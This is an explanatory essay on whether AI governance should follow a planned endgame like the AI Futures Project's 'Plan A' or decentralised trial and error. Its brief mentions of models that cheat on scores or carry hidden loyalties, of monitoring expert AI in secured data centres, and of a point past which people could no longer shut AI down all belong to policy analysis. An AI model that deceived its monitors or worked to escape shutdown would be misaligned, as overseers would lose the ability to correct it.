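# How proponents of planned AI endgames answer the knowledge problem

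## The knowledge problem and what it says against planned endgames

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who expect it within years or decades disagree about whether governments should settle in advance how it arrives. One detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In its recommended course, Plan A, the US and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence by a decade, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

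Séb Krier, an AI company employee who once worked for the UK government, thinks Plan A is the wrong kind of document to write. He argues that governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open. A step-by-step design from first principles may work for a narrow question, he says, but the economy and AI together are far too large a subject. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's members quote him at length and dispute nearly every line.

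Krier's complaint draws on an older argument, known as the knowledge problem, that no central planner can gather the knowledge needed to direct a complex society because it is dispersed, partly unspoken and always changing. Here the argument is applied to planned endgames, which are designs for how the transition to superintelligence should go and what stable state it should reach. Planners are people who favour any such design, including those who would shut down the development of more capable AI altogether. Decentralists trust many independent actors, learning by trial and error, more than any overall plan.

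Many people hold some of both views. Krier makes an exception for a few dangers, including biosecurity risks, that he thinks warrant precautions. Plan A has no global regulator, and each country would regulate its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. One of the plan's authors wrote in a comment on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that nations would still "muddle through" case by case under the deal. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* at first listed Krier's charge that a "cadre of elites" would choose the permissible research among his false representations. A later version dropped the charge from the list, though its authors still think it misleading. So part of the dispute is over whether Plan A counts as central planning.

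### Why the knowledge never reaches a centre

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a single authority could direct a whole economy. In his view, no single mind ever has all the relevant facts, a settled ranking of what people want and a full list of the available means. If one did, finding the best use of resources would be a problem in pure logic. Instead, the facts are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Knowledge of ends is scattered too, since only individuals know how much their various purposes matter to them.

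Hayek's argument leaves room for planning. Under competition everyone plans their own affairs, while under central planning one authority plans for everyone. He thought the better system was the one that made fuller use of what people know, and that the answer depended on the kind of knowledge involved. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. A planner can use this concession by arguing that the decisive facts about AI are technical.

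Much useful knowledge, though, concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One person knows that a certain machine is idle. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Nobody could turn such knowledge into general rules, and most of it is soon out of date.

A central office could not collect all this knowledge, because it works from statistics, and officials compile statistics by lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other details. A decision may depend on those details. Constant change adds to the problem. Hayek argued that totals for a whole economy hold steady only because people make fresh arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. The steady totals can lead economists to think that little needs deciding between building one factory and the next.

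Leaving decisions to the person on the spot creates the opposite difficulty, since that person knows very little about the rest of the economy. Prices supply the information they lack. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin turns up somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. The price of tin rises, and its users economise without needing to know which of the two happened. They only need to know how much harder tin has become to get, compared with the other things they use. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, so the users of those substitutes economise too. The adjustment spreads through tens of thousands of people, of whom perhaps a handful know what started it.

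Hayek's work on markets has persuaded even people who dislike most of his other views. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) called himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, but still wrote that Hayek's side had long ago won its debate with the central planners.

Applying the argument to AI governance means extending it beyond markets. Hayek thought the same problem arose with language and most of our cultural inheritance, where people follow rules they do not understand and so draw on knowledge that none of them has individually. But while he explained in detail how prices convey information, he said little about custom except that people built new practices on habits that had already proved successful. An AI transition has no obvious counterpart to prices. The extension may still be right, but economists' support for the original argument does not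 apply to it.

### What planners leave out in order to see

The political scientist James C. Scott came to a similar view through history. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he asked why so many grand schemes to improve people's lives had ended up harming them. He argued that officials cannot see a society directly, so they simplify it with permanent surnames, land registers and standard measures until they can read it from a distance. He called this legibility. It can be useful. A dispatcher can send an ambulance to Route 77, but "the Durham Road" could mean any of several roads in Connecticut, because locals in different places use the same name. The trouble is that officials leave out whatever did not serve their purpose when they drew up the categories.

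Scott opened with scientific forestry, an example he retold more briefly in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials wanted revenue from the crown's forests, so they reduced each forest to one number, the timber income it could yield in a year. Foresters sorted trees into five sizes, surveyed sample plots and drew up tables of expected growth. The tables left out the leaves that villagers used as fodder, the bark they used for medicines and tanning, and the insects, birds and undergrowth.

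Then the foresters remade the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows. For nearly a century this produced steady yields at low cost. But the new plantations depended on soil that the old forest had built up. Once the trees had used it up, growth fell steeply, and a forest of identical trees had little defence against storms, blight and disease.

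The case is useful to decentralists because the scheme did very well for decades by the only measure the planners kept, while damage built up in things they had stopped counting. How far one can generalise from it is less certain. DeLong pointed out that Scott could have looked instead at England, where the systematic experiments of the agricultural revolution taught farmers a great deal about rotating crops and feeding the soil.

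Scott called the knowledge that such schemes push aside *metis*. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) explains in *High Modernism made our world* that metis is the practical skill people build up through long practice at tasks that are similar but never quite the same. A farmer's feel for a particular field and its weather is an example. This goes a little beyond Hayek's example of the idle machine, because somebody could at least report where the machine is, while a farmer often cannot put the skill into words at all.

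Simplification alone did not produce the worst disasters, in Scott's account. He held that four conditions had to come together:

1. Officials impose an administrative order on nature and society, which makes both legible.
2. They hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an overconfident faith that science and engineering can redesign social life from top to bottom.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design through.
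4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

He considered legibility by itself an ordinary tool of government, as necessary to people's welfare and freedom as it is useful to a despot. Any verified AI slowdown needs a good deal of legibility, because somebody has to know where the computing power is and what people are doing with it. Krier and his opponents disagree about whether the other three conditions would come with it. Krier warns that the monitoring would hand states the structures they need for repression. Plan A answers that the US government can already look into data centres if it wants to, and that publishing the research would let outsiders check the regulators' work.

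DeLong also complained that Scott's main points were Hayek's and that the book hardly credited Hayek. DeLong has a case, but Scott disagreed with Hayek on a point that decentralists tend to overlook. Scott thought that large-scale capitalism flattens local variety as much as any state does, except that capitalists' simplifications must be profitable. Farrell finds the same high modernism in Silicon Valley, among entrepreneurs who expected algorithms to make society more efficient and harmonious. A decentralist who cites Scott against a government plan therefore has to explain why a few very large AI companies are not planners of the kind Scott feared.

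### Deciding without an agreed goal

Farrell thinks Scott never had a compelling answer for what people should do instead if nobody can know enough to plan. The political scientist Charles Lindblom offered one in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), and Krier borrows his phrase.

Lindblom asked his readers to imagine an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. An administrator using what he called the root method first lists and ranks every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The administrator then surveys all possible policies and calculates how well each would serve the ranked values. Lindblom thought people could do this only for very simple problems. For anything complicated, they lack both the information and the agreement on values, and they often discover what they value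 only when they face a choice between two actual policies.

Administrators therefore use the branch method, or muddling through, which means handling problems by small, reversible steps as they arise, without an agreed final goal. The official in the example chooses a modest aim, such as keeping prices level, and ignores most other values for now. The official then compares a few options, mostly small departures from current policy, using experience with similar steps. The official picks one, expects it to succeed only in part, and later repeats the process.

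Lindblom's reasons for this method form the positive half of the decentralists' case. An official knows from earlier steps roughly what another step of the same kind will do. Small steps also require no predictions beyond what anyone knows. Each step tests the prediction behind the previous one, and the official can usually undo a bad step fairly soon. Lindblom thought policymakers who work this way avoid serious lasting mistakes.

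The method also lets people cooperate when they would never agree on a final goal. Lindblom observed that American liberals and conservatives both voted to extend old-age insurance, the liberals because they wanted a stronger federal welfare programme and the conservatives because they hoped that unions would then ask employers for less in private pensions. If Congress had first needed to agree on a theory of the good society, it would not have passed the extension. A planned endgame requires something close to that agreement, since it specifies the stable state that the world is supposed to reach.

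Lindblom admitted that officials who use this method will neglect important consequences because they look at only a few options. He answered that in a society with many organised interests, nearly every important value has a group that watches over it. If one agency overlooks something, another group will complain, and the next round of policy can correct it.

### The objection, premise by premise

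The knowledge-problem argument against planned endgames has nine premises, drawn from Hayek, Scott, Lindblom and Krier. No single critic sets out the whole argument in order. The right-hand column shows how planners who reject each premise answer it.

| | Premise | The planners' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To steer the transition to superintelligence towards a chosen stable state, a planner must know in detail how AI will develop, how people will respond and what they value. | Preventing a catastrophe takes much less knowledge than running an economy, and Hayek himself accepted some general prohibitions. |
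| 2 | That knowledge is dispersed, partly unspoken and always changing, so no planner can gather it. | Planners mostly leave this one alone. |
| 3 | A plan fixes its main measures before the knowledge exists, and can learn little afterwards. | A plan can state in advance what people will watch, what will trigger a change and who may revise it. |
| 4 | Institutions that grew out of past trial and error will also serve against the dangers of AI. | Those institutions adapted to earlier threats, and superintelligence has no precedent. |
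| 5 | Small steps from present policy can keep pace with the problem. | Small steps suffice only when conditions are fairly stable, as the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror objected to Lindblom in 1964. |
| 6 | Independent actors have good reason to act on what they know, so their separate choices add up to a tolerable result. | Companies and states can understand the danger perfectly well and race anyway, because their incentives push them to. |
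| 7 | Societies will survive the mistakes they make along the way, and learn from them. | Some dangers are one-shot risks, whose first full occurrence leaves no chance to correct the mistake. |
| 8 | When the evidence is not decisive, the people who want an overall design must prove their case. | The people who want to build superintelligence should have to prove theirs. |
| 9 | Urgency is no excuse for skipping that proof, because emergency powers weaken the very people who would catch a planner's mistakes. | The emergency may be real, and law can limit emergency measures in scope and time. |
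| | Conclusion: societies should meet superintelligence by muddling through, without a planned endgame. | |

The second premise may come to be disputed. Farrell asks whether machine learning can capture some of the tacit knowledge that Hayek and Scott valued, since a language model is neither a set of explicit rules nor a craftsman's skill, but he leaves the question open. If it can, a future planner could gather more of this knowledge than Hayek thought possible, and so could everyone else with access to the same models.

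Refuting one premise is enough to defeat the argument, but it does not always do much to support planning. If a mistake with superintelligence could be fatal, then trial and error is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that a planner would know enough to do better. A badly informed plan could itself be the fatal mistake. Arguments that a planner needs to know little, or that people can revise a plan well as they learn more, address that worry directly. Even so, a workable plan may be worse than trial and error if people can survive the mistakes made along the way.

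## The case for trial and error in AI governance

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, published his criticism of Plan A in July 2026. He does not object to preparing for advanced AI, but in the passages that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes, he complains that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves people too little room to try things and make mistakes.

Krier objects in part to Plan A's format. It is a story with dates, and anyone who writes such a story can pick assumptions that lead to the outcome they favour. Readers then end up arguing within those assumptions. The story also mixes predictions with recommendations, as the project's members concede, and its detail can make it look more coherent than it is.

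The assumptions bother Krier more. The project's members expect AI to transform the economy very quickly, with explosive growth soon afterwards. Krier calls such views overstated, though not absurd, but he compares stacking one disputed assumption on another to a highly leveraged bet. Plan A's drastic measures, such as caps on computing power and compulsory publication of research, all depend on those assumptions. A government that had kept its options open would lose less if one of them proved wrong.

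Krier also thinks people have already muddled through fairly well. In 2018 a prominent AI safety organisation told him that the task was to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and then hand the solution to the UN. He sees Plan A as a more elaborate version of much the same idea. Since 2018, companies, academics and activists have begun work on outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of models' reasoning and written arguments that a system is safe. Many people had thought none of this would happen, and nobody needed an overall plan to start it. The project's members are glad of the work but don't see why it counts against having an overall plan.

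Krier's last worry is who would hold the powers a plan creates. Plan A aims to stop AI companies from gathering too much power. He answers that state machinery enabled more of history's horrors than commerce did. In his view, the plan's inspections would catch a country that broke the deal but would do much less to stop a government from abusing its new powers at home.

### Bargaining instead of regulation

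Krier finds it unimaginative to picture superintelligence curing cancer while governance still consists of top-down control. He prefers polycentric institutions, in which many separate bodies make decisions and people can compare the results. His earlier essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity, describes how AI might help build them.

The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without any regulation. Usually, finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs the people affected more than the deal is worth. Krier thinks these costs are the main reason societies have resorted to planners. AI agents that act for individuals could bring the costs close to zero.

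Suppose the AI agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. Ten thousand residents of a poor district could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's fumes.

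Krier's agents would supply prices, which an AI transition otherwise lacks, for things people now fight over in planning meetings, like fumes, noise and ugly buildings. But Krier accepts that no price could deal with an easy recipe for nuclear weapons or a devastating pathogen, and he wants the state to prohibit such things outright. The state would also run the courts and protect basic rights, while democratic politics would decide who starts with which entitlement, such as a right to quiet or a right to make noise.

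The essay applies the same approach to alignment. The law would set the outer limits on what any agent may do, companies would compete within those limits, and users would adjust their agents to suit themselves. Krier describes the result as a massive parallel experiment. People would switch away from an agent that served them badly, whereas a failure in a single central AI would be a catastrophe. He admits that this means muddling through and will disappoint anyone who wants a guarantee.

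### Learning from what people release

Krier believes that people come to understand a technology by developing it. In his criticism of Plan A, he argues that researchers know far more about AI models than they did a few years ago, and that they would be much worse off if everyone had stopped at GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. The project's members agree about GPT-2, and under their plan, AI capabilities would keep increasing for some time before a pause.

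AI developers call their version of this argument iterative deployment. A company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, corrects what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable model. The public gets used to AI gradually, and the company discovers problems while its models are still fairly weak.

Releasing a model reveals faults that its makers missed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave several examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A more serious failure involved software from the company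 Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Self-driving cars are an example of the whole cycle. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Narayanan and Kapoor say the careful companies also did better commercially. Waymo expanded cautiously and led the field on safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Several federal, state and local regulators oversaw the industry lightly but could always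 revoke a licence, so it is also an example of the polycentric regulation that Krier wants.

Cars suit trial and error because everybody can see a crash and usually knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, companies have arguably neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Releasing products and then correcting their faults will work much better for the first kind.

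Developers also have a commercial reason to make the corrections. Krier points out that no company wants an agent that cheats to get a good score. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar point about Plan A in a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Tabarrok thinks alignment has improved alongside capability because customers value it. He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about how to make a safe version of Claude Mythos, a much later Anthropic model that drew a response from the White House.

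### Why a slow spread gives societies time

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity and the internet. They still expect it to bring profound changes, but they expect most of them to take decades.

They separate four stages that people tend to lump together: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to benefit. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last one much. Electric dynamos were everywhere, but they didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed workers, and they could only learn how by experimenting.

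Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar lag in software that predicts people's behaviour. Most of the roughly 50 uses they had listed, including predicting criminal risk and child maltreatment, still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. People may not use a new capability even when it costs them nothing extra to try. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

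Part of the knowledge problem is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system cannot simply read it. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to go through its own trial and error. Some knowledge does not exist yet and would require experiments on people, as with new drugs or economic policies, and societies limit how fast anyone may run those experiments. Even an AI that designed experiments brilliantly would have to wait for the results.

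Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. Regulators, employers, insurers and users therefore all have chances to step in between a new capability and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this would still be true even if AI systems began to improve their own design, because the limits they have in mind lie outside the systems.

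By 2026 the economic figures still matched their predictions, and the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with this part of their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Growth had been average, US unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed exposed to AI. These figures don't rule out faster change later.

Thompson was much less convinced about safety. In a 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a slow spread does not help much there. A criminal can misuse a new model without first retraining a workforce or rebuilding a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument, about defence, to address misuse.

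### Defences in many hands

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They prefer it to nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous technology), which they consider brittle.

Proponents of trial and error use phishing emails to explain where defences should go. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. If the developer trains the model to refuse, honest users lose a useful tool, while a determined fraudster can still get the email by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they operate where the attack takes place. They also stop fraudsters who don't use AI. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be to screen orders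 for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- **General resilience.** Governments protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity.** Governments fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems.
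- **Specific defences.** Governments set up early warning systems, require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage software makers to use AI defensively.
- **Wide distribution.** Governments promote competition and open models, and divide authority among several regulators.

They expect the first three groups to help no matter what AI turns out to be. Wide distribution would help if AI is a normal technology, but they acknowledge it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course.

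Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Programmers have long used fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would send a program down each possible path. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have been superhuman for years, finding flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them for free, yet they became core tools of defence. Defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the defensive side of the industry paid for much of the development. Google later added language models to its own fuzzing tools and found flaws in open-source software more effectively.

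So the ability to find flaws has already improved hugely once, and governments did not have to restrict the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan see language models as a further improvement on the same tools. The precedent is reassuring for organisations with engineers who can run the tests and fix what they find. It is less reassuring for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often lack such engineers and which Kapoor and Narayanan say will be at real risk. They want public money for AI-assisted testing of these systems, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws in them.

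Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition did not go smoothly. Worms spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and much of the defence came after the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is plausible that government action could have reduced the harm.

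Resilience needs legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to pass warnings quickly to thousands of hospitals and utilities. They admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Even on measures that people on both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, they had seen no concrete federal action when they wrote their reply. A president can restrict a few AI companies with little help from others, which makes restrictions tempting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan was more optimistic about preparations for catastrophic risks, saying that "we have work to do but we're on track".

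A run of computer failures in November 2026 made the weakness easy to see. A fault at the US aviation regulator halted every flight in the country, and within days United Airlines, several banks and Apple also had outages. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, wrote that the incidents were unrelated, that cyberattacks had not caused them and that AI did not seem to be responsible. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, put more of the blame on AI. He argued that AI attackers were multiplying and that firms were rushing out software fixes that broke other things. If he is right, patching, a standard tool of resilience, can cause outages when rushed. Both explanations suggest that current systems have little resilience to build on.

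### How capable decentralists expect AI to become

Krier, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the developers who favour iterative deployment all think people learn most about AI by using it. They expect many separate parties to notice and fix mistakes, and most mistakes to be small enough to fix. Krier still wants firm prohibitions on the worst dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want a state that regulates, spends and coordinates much better than the present one.

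They have quite different futures in mind, though. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They focus on power over the world, which humans have always gained through tools. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people using simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. In their guide they acknowledge that they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this risk rises if AI learns to improve itself.

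Krier is willing to call future agents superintelligent, individually and collectively, but he rejects the idea of one enormous mind with its own drives. He expects many kinds of specialised systems that people use for their own purposes, and he thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap is unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, the leading AI companies do expect superintelligence soon. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's case for iterative deployment, theirs therefore depends on each model being similar enough to the next for the lessons to carry over, right up to systems far more capable than people.

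In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Krier wrote that people's views on AI policy depend less on how seriously they take advanced AI than on whether they most fear AI systems, companies or governments taking too much power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, however, thinks the two sides are divided by how capable they expect AI to become. He would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards Plan A if he were confident superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He says he has no idea which world he is in, and for now he backs work he thinks is worth doing in both, including mathematically verified software, secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz approves of this work but doubts it would be enough against a superintelligence.

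## What the planners propose

The AI Futures Project's scenario tells a story year by year from 2027 to 2040. Its six authors chose this form because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The subtitle in the project's announcement is "The least bad plan we currently know of". Daniel Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* that people who would rather muddle through should also write out what that would look like.

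The story is deliberately optimistic about America. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the authors would expect in reality, which includes cheating when that benefits them. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the story's text but is not a listed author. In 2029 a US president decides that the race to superintelligence has to end and proposes a deal. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

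### Finding the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The plan therefore starts with hardware. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much power. A handful of factories make the chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones.

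The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives the scenario's figures. Companies begin by declaring any purchase of computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), which costs about $100 million. Within a year, the governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. About 1% of sales still cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these missing chips. For the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

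Alexander says the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, each government is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Both figures are forecasts by people who favour the plan.

Each government then moves the chips to licensed data centres that the other may inspect, and inspectors at the factories make sure that new chips go there too. Monitoring equipment shows each government what the other's data centres are doing. Alexander thinks engineers could have this equipment ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of a few billion dollars, after which monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In the meantime, companies stop training new models but keep running the ones they have. By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined the deal, whose members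 call themselves the Consortium.

### Public research and a shared ceiling

Training resumes in 2030. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still build the models, but they have to publish almost everything about how they do it. Conversations with customers stay private, and so do the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the planners' reasons for withholding the weights: a secret project could use published weights to catch up quickly, and anyone could strip out the safeguards.

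Publication is meant to let rival companies and outside auditors raise the alarm about unsafe work. Publication would also make it much harder for a company or a president to train hidden loyalties into a model. Since everyone could read the research, dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders, which would spread power more widely.

Under the plan, the US and China would set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together, at the same pace. Regulators would approve a more capable system only if its developer makes a convincing case that it is safe. If one country dislikes what it sees in another's research, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no actual procedure for making such decisions.

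The Consortium prefers to make AI more capable through larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. The drawback, as Kokotajlo explained to Rodriguez, is that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing during the deal. If the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times more computing power than when they stopped.

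The planners' remedy is to put the new data centres where their owners could not defend them. China builds its data centres in Canada, and the US builds in Mongolia. If the deal fails, the US and Canada move to seize the Chinese chips, but China destroys the chips first. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War nuclear doctrine.

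Plan A also reaches well beyond AI companies. In the scenario, AI and robots make the US economy grow by about 50% in 2032, and the governments worry that a country growing faster than its rival could soon overpower it. They confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones, limit the growth of computing power and robots, and allocate 35% of both to the US, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. Businesses buy permits to use them. The fees fund a citizen's dividend for American adults, which starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035.

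These limits are the part of Plan A closest to the planning that Hayek criticised, since a few governments would decide how much of an essential resource the world may have. But they would not decide what each business does with it. A market in permits would leave much of that to prices.

### The pause and the handover

In the plan, AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium then stops making it more capable. Developers run these systems only inside secured data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. The planners don't expect such precautions to hold a superintelligence, so they have the Consortium pause before anyone builds one.

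During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. He thinks a billion AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years, if they are honest and really trying. The early work therefore goes into making these systems trustworthy enough to help with the rest. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

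In the story, researchers succeed, and governments begin to hand over power around 2040. Alexander divides government into two layers. AI systems take charge of the fundamentals, including nuclear weapons, so they can refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. Elected or party leaders still make everyday policy. Regulators then loosen the limits, and the AI systems proceed carefully to superintelligence. Alexander would let them take until 2100 if they said they needed that long.

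According to Hamamoto, people eventually hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down. Plan A is meant to keep every step before that point reversible. The decision that most needs to be right therefore comes at the end, and it depends on knowing whether an AI system is trustworthy, which nobody can yet establish. The plan relies on researchers learning how to establish this in the extra years it gives them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

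In the scenario, Congress passes only a modest transparency law before the deal with China. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he possibly regretted this, because China would be more likely to join if the US had already put a good version of the rules into effect at home. In September he urged a US Senate subcommittee to make AI companies more transparent and to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half of their computing power on research and development, and suggested something like 10% instead.

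### Why Plan A does not go more slowly

The planners propose a delay of ten years, which seems short if superintelligence is so dangerous. Alexander explains that they also worry about taking too long, mainly because the deal could fall apart. The START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments did nothing useful with an AI deal for fifty years, they would probably end up back in the race.

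*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay critical of the plan, reports that the planners' own analysis gives a deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That risk is uncomfortably high for a schedule that needs the deal to last from 2029 to 2040. It also explains why the planners want to make AI more capable during the early 2030s. If the deal failed halfway, researchers would at least have had several years of help from better AI.

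Hidden chips set another time limit. If China kept the untraced 1.5% and secretly used it to develop a military AI, the planners calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would give an honest partner time to finish the work on alignment.

Chips and algorithms keep improving. A model that today needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only the equipment of a university department. Inspectors could then no longer check that nobody was training a dangerous system. Phones and home computers are not yet a serious worry, because *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world. Governments could slow hardware improvement somewhat without much sacrifice, but stopping it might require authoritarian measures or a much poorer economy.

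Alexander adds a consideration that the authors left out of the main text. AI might help prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters, so each year of delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. As work on alignment makes AI safer, waiting will eventually do more harm than good. He thinks this will happen in decades, not centuries.

### Stopping altogether

Under Plan S, governments halt the development of more capable AI. In the scenario's version, they track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People can keep using existing models, and companies can run about twice as much AI for their customers because they no longer need chips for training. Secret projects appear in many places, but the research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

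Plan A says that Plan S, which would halt the training of large models, might be the better plan. It grants that Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who lack expertise would be less likely to botch it. A regulator enforcing a halt has to find out whether anyone is training a large model. A regulator under Plan A also has to judge whether each new model is safe, which is much harder. But Plan A expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade, with researchers having learned less about alignment than they would have under Plan A. It favors versions of Plan S in which the halt lasts several years and development then resumes under a safer plan. Regulators would still have to judge whether new models are safe, but they would have more time to prepare.

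Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagrees about what researchers would learn. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should approach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some hope in Plan A, because attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

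His argument is also about the limits of planners' knowledge. A decade of research helps only if the people in charge can tell a real solution from one that looks right. If they can't, they may confidently hand over power on the basis of a solution that doesn't work.

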